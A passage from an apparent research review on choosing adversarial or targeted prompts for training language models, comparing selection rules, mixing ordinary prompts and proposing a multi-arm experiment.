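In the randomized trial, randomly chosen questions from the adversarial sessions usually trained better models than the questions that had fooled the target model. For preference prompts, another reason to avoid the worst failures is that if all the answers to a prompt are equally bad, comparing them can't teach the policy what a better answer looks like.

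Ye and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the prompts to rewrite. The table gives win rates after one round.

| Prompts that the rule favours | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal chances) | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Lowest average score | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Highest average score | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Highest variance in scores | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| Widest gap (eva's rule) | 60.1 | 55.4 |
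| Narrowest gap | 52.3 | 53.8 |

On Arena-Hard, favouring the prompts that the policy answered worst scored slightly lower than giving every prompt an equal chance, and on AlpacaEval it scored slightly higher. This lack of a clear benefit weakly supports the prediction. The widest-gap rule did better than equal chances on both tests, so some selection does seem to help. It is hard to explain why the variance and gap rules ended more than five points apart on Arena-Hard, since both measure how much the scores differ, and Chu and colleagues successfully chose tasks by the standard deviation of their scores. Variation between single training runs may account for some of the difference.

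The table covers the selection of prompts before rewriting. After rewriting, eva keeps a random sample of the new prompts, including those the policy answers well, so its prompts are more like the random samples in the randomized trial than the sets of successful attacks. No experiment appears to have compared this with keeping only the rewritten prompts that the policy answers badly.

In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) generated maths problems from a model's persistent failures, then kept only those that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This filter works in the opposite direction from adversarial collection because it excludes the worst failures. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on eight maths tests, against 46.7% for one that trained for as many steps on the original problems. Their model also had 40,000 additional problems, so this main comparison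 does not isolate the effect of targeting or of the filter.

### Ordinary prompts in the mix will protect general quality

Models trained on adversarial questions kept their accuracy on ordinary ones when SQuAD questions stayed in the training data. By analogy, a policy trained only on targeted prompts should get worse at ordinary requests, and mixing in ordinary prompts should prevent this.

In the online version, Ye and colleagues varied the share of rewritten prompts in each training batch. After 30,000 prompts, the Arena-Hard win rates were 61.3, 62.4 and 62.0 with shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. These small differences suggest that a developer can include many ordinary prompts with little loss in win rate. They don't show whether ordinary prompts protect performance on ordinary requests, because every arm included some and the comparison did not test such requests.

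Another detail of the online version counts against the prediction. Half of each batch comes from the original prompts until they run out. Based on the published settings, this happens after about 17,000 to 18,000 training prompts, and the policy then trains only on rewritten ones. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate still rose from 57.1 at 20,000 prompts to 61.0 at 30,000. The rewritten prompts may have done no harm because they were made from ordinary ones. A policy that already answers most requests well may also need less protection than BERT did.

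Liang and colleagues also mixed their generated problems with the original set, and Li and colleagues reserved a tenth of each round's training data for earlier examples, but neither study's main comparison tested the effect of mixing. No published preference experiment appears to have compared training on targeted prompts alone with training on both targeted and ordinary prompts, using ordinary requests as the test.

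### Design choices

The earlier results and the newer evidence both support ranking prompts by how much their answers differ in quality, rather than by how low the answers score, and keeping the rewritten prompts even if the policy answers some of them well. When every answer is poor, improving the best one may help. Ye and colleagues had the policy rewrite its best answer before training, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 60.1 to 61.9.

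A second judge, preferably from a different model family, should check the flagged prompts, and people should grade a sample in every round. If the share of false weaknesses rises sharply, improving the judging is more useful than running another round of prompts. Retraining the reward model may also help. When Chu and colleagues kept theirs fixed, progress stopped after three rounds, and the average score on open-ended tests ended 4.4 points lower.

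Limits on repetition should apply to the type of task rather than its wording. Li and colleagues compare each new question with eight others from the same batch and reject it if a model judges any of them to be the same type of problem. If a share p of the batch is of the question's type, the question passes with probability about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. This makes common types rarer without anyone listing them in advance. With this limit and a check for invalid questions, the model was still 5.8 points above its starting score after ten rounds.

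Keeping ordinary prompts at about half of the mixture is a cautious default. In Shirali and colleagues' theory, that share keeps the guarantee for ordinary inputs from weakening over the rounds, and eva showed no measurable decline at 50%.

### Experiments that would test the predictions

One experiment could test most of the predictions. Four copies of the same policy would train for at least ten rounds on equal numbers of prompts, with the same reward model and several random seeds. The first copy would get new prompts from ordinary users. The second would get rewritten versions of random user prompts, to separate the effect of rewriting from that of targeting. The third would get rewritten prompts chosen for the original policy's weaknesses, and the fourth would get rewritten prompts chosen for the updated policy's weaknesses. Blinded human judges would compare the copies' answers to ordinary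 requests and to difficult prompts written against an unrelated model.

| Prediction | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains concentrate on similar prompts | Targeted and ordinary arms on both kinds of test | The targeted arm leads by as much on ordinary requests |
| Ordinary prompts win early, targeted ones late | All four arms after every round | The targeted arms lead from the start or never catch up |
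| False weaknesses grow | People grade 200 flagged prompts per round | The false share stays flat while the policy improves |
| Prompts narrow | Targeting with and without a limit on task types | Both arms cover equally many types |
| The worst failures do less than whole batches | Equal numbers of rewritten prompts, either the lowest-scoring or a random draw | The lowest-scoring prompts train a better policy on ordinary requests |
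| Ordinary prompts protect general quality | Mixtures with 0%, 25% and 50% ordinary prompts | All three do equally well on ordinary requests |

Grading 200 prompts in each round would estimate the share of false weaknesses to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to detect a rise as steep as the formula's. Over ten rounds, people would grade 2,000 prompts per arm, which is little work compared with the 36,000 questions that crowd workers wrote for AdversarialQA.
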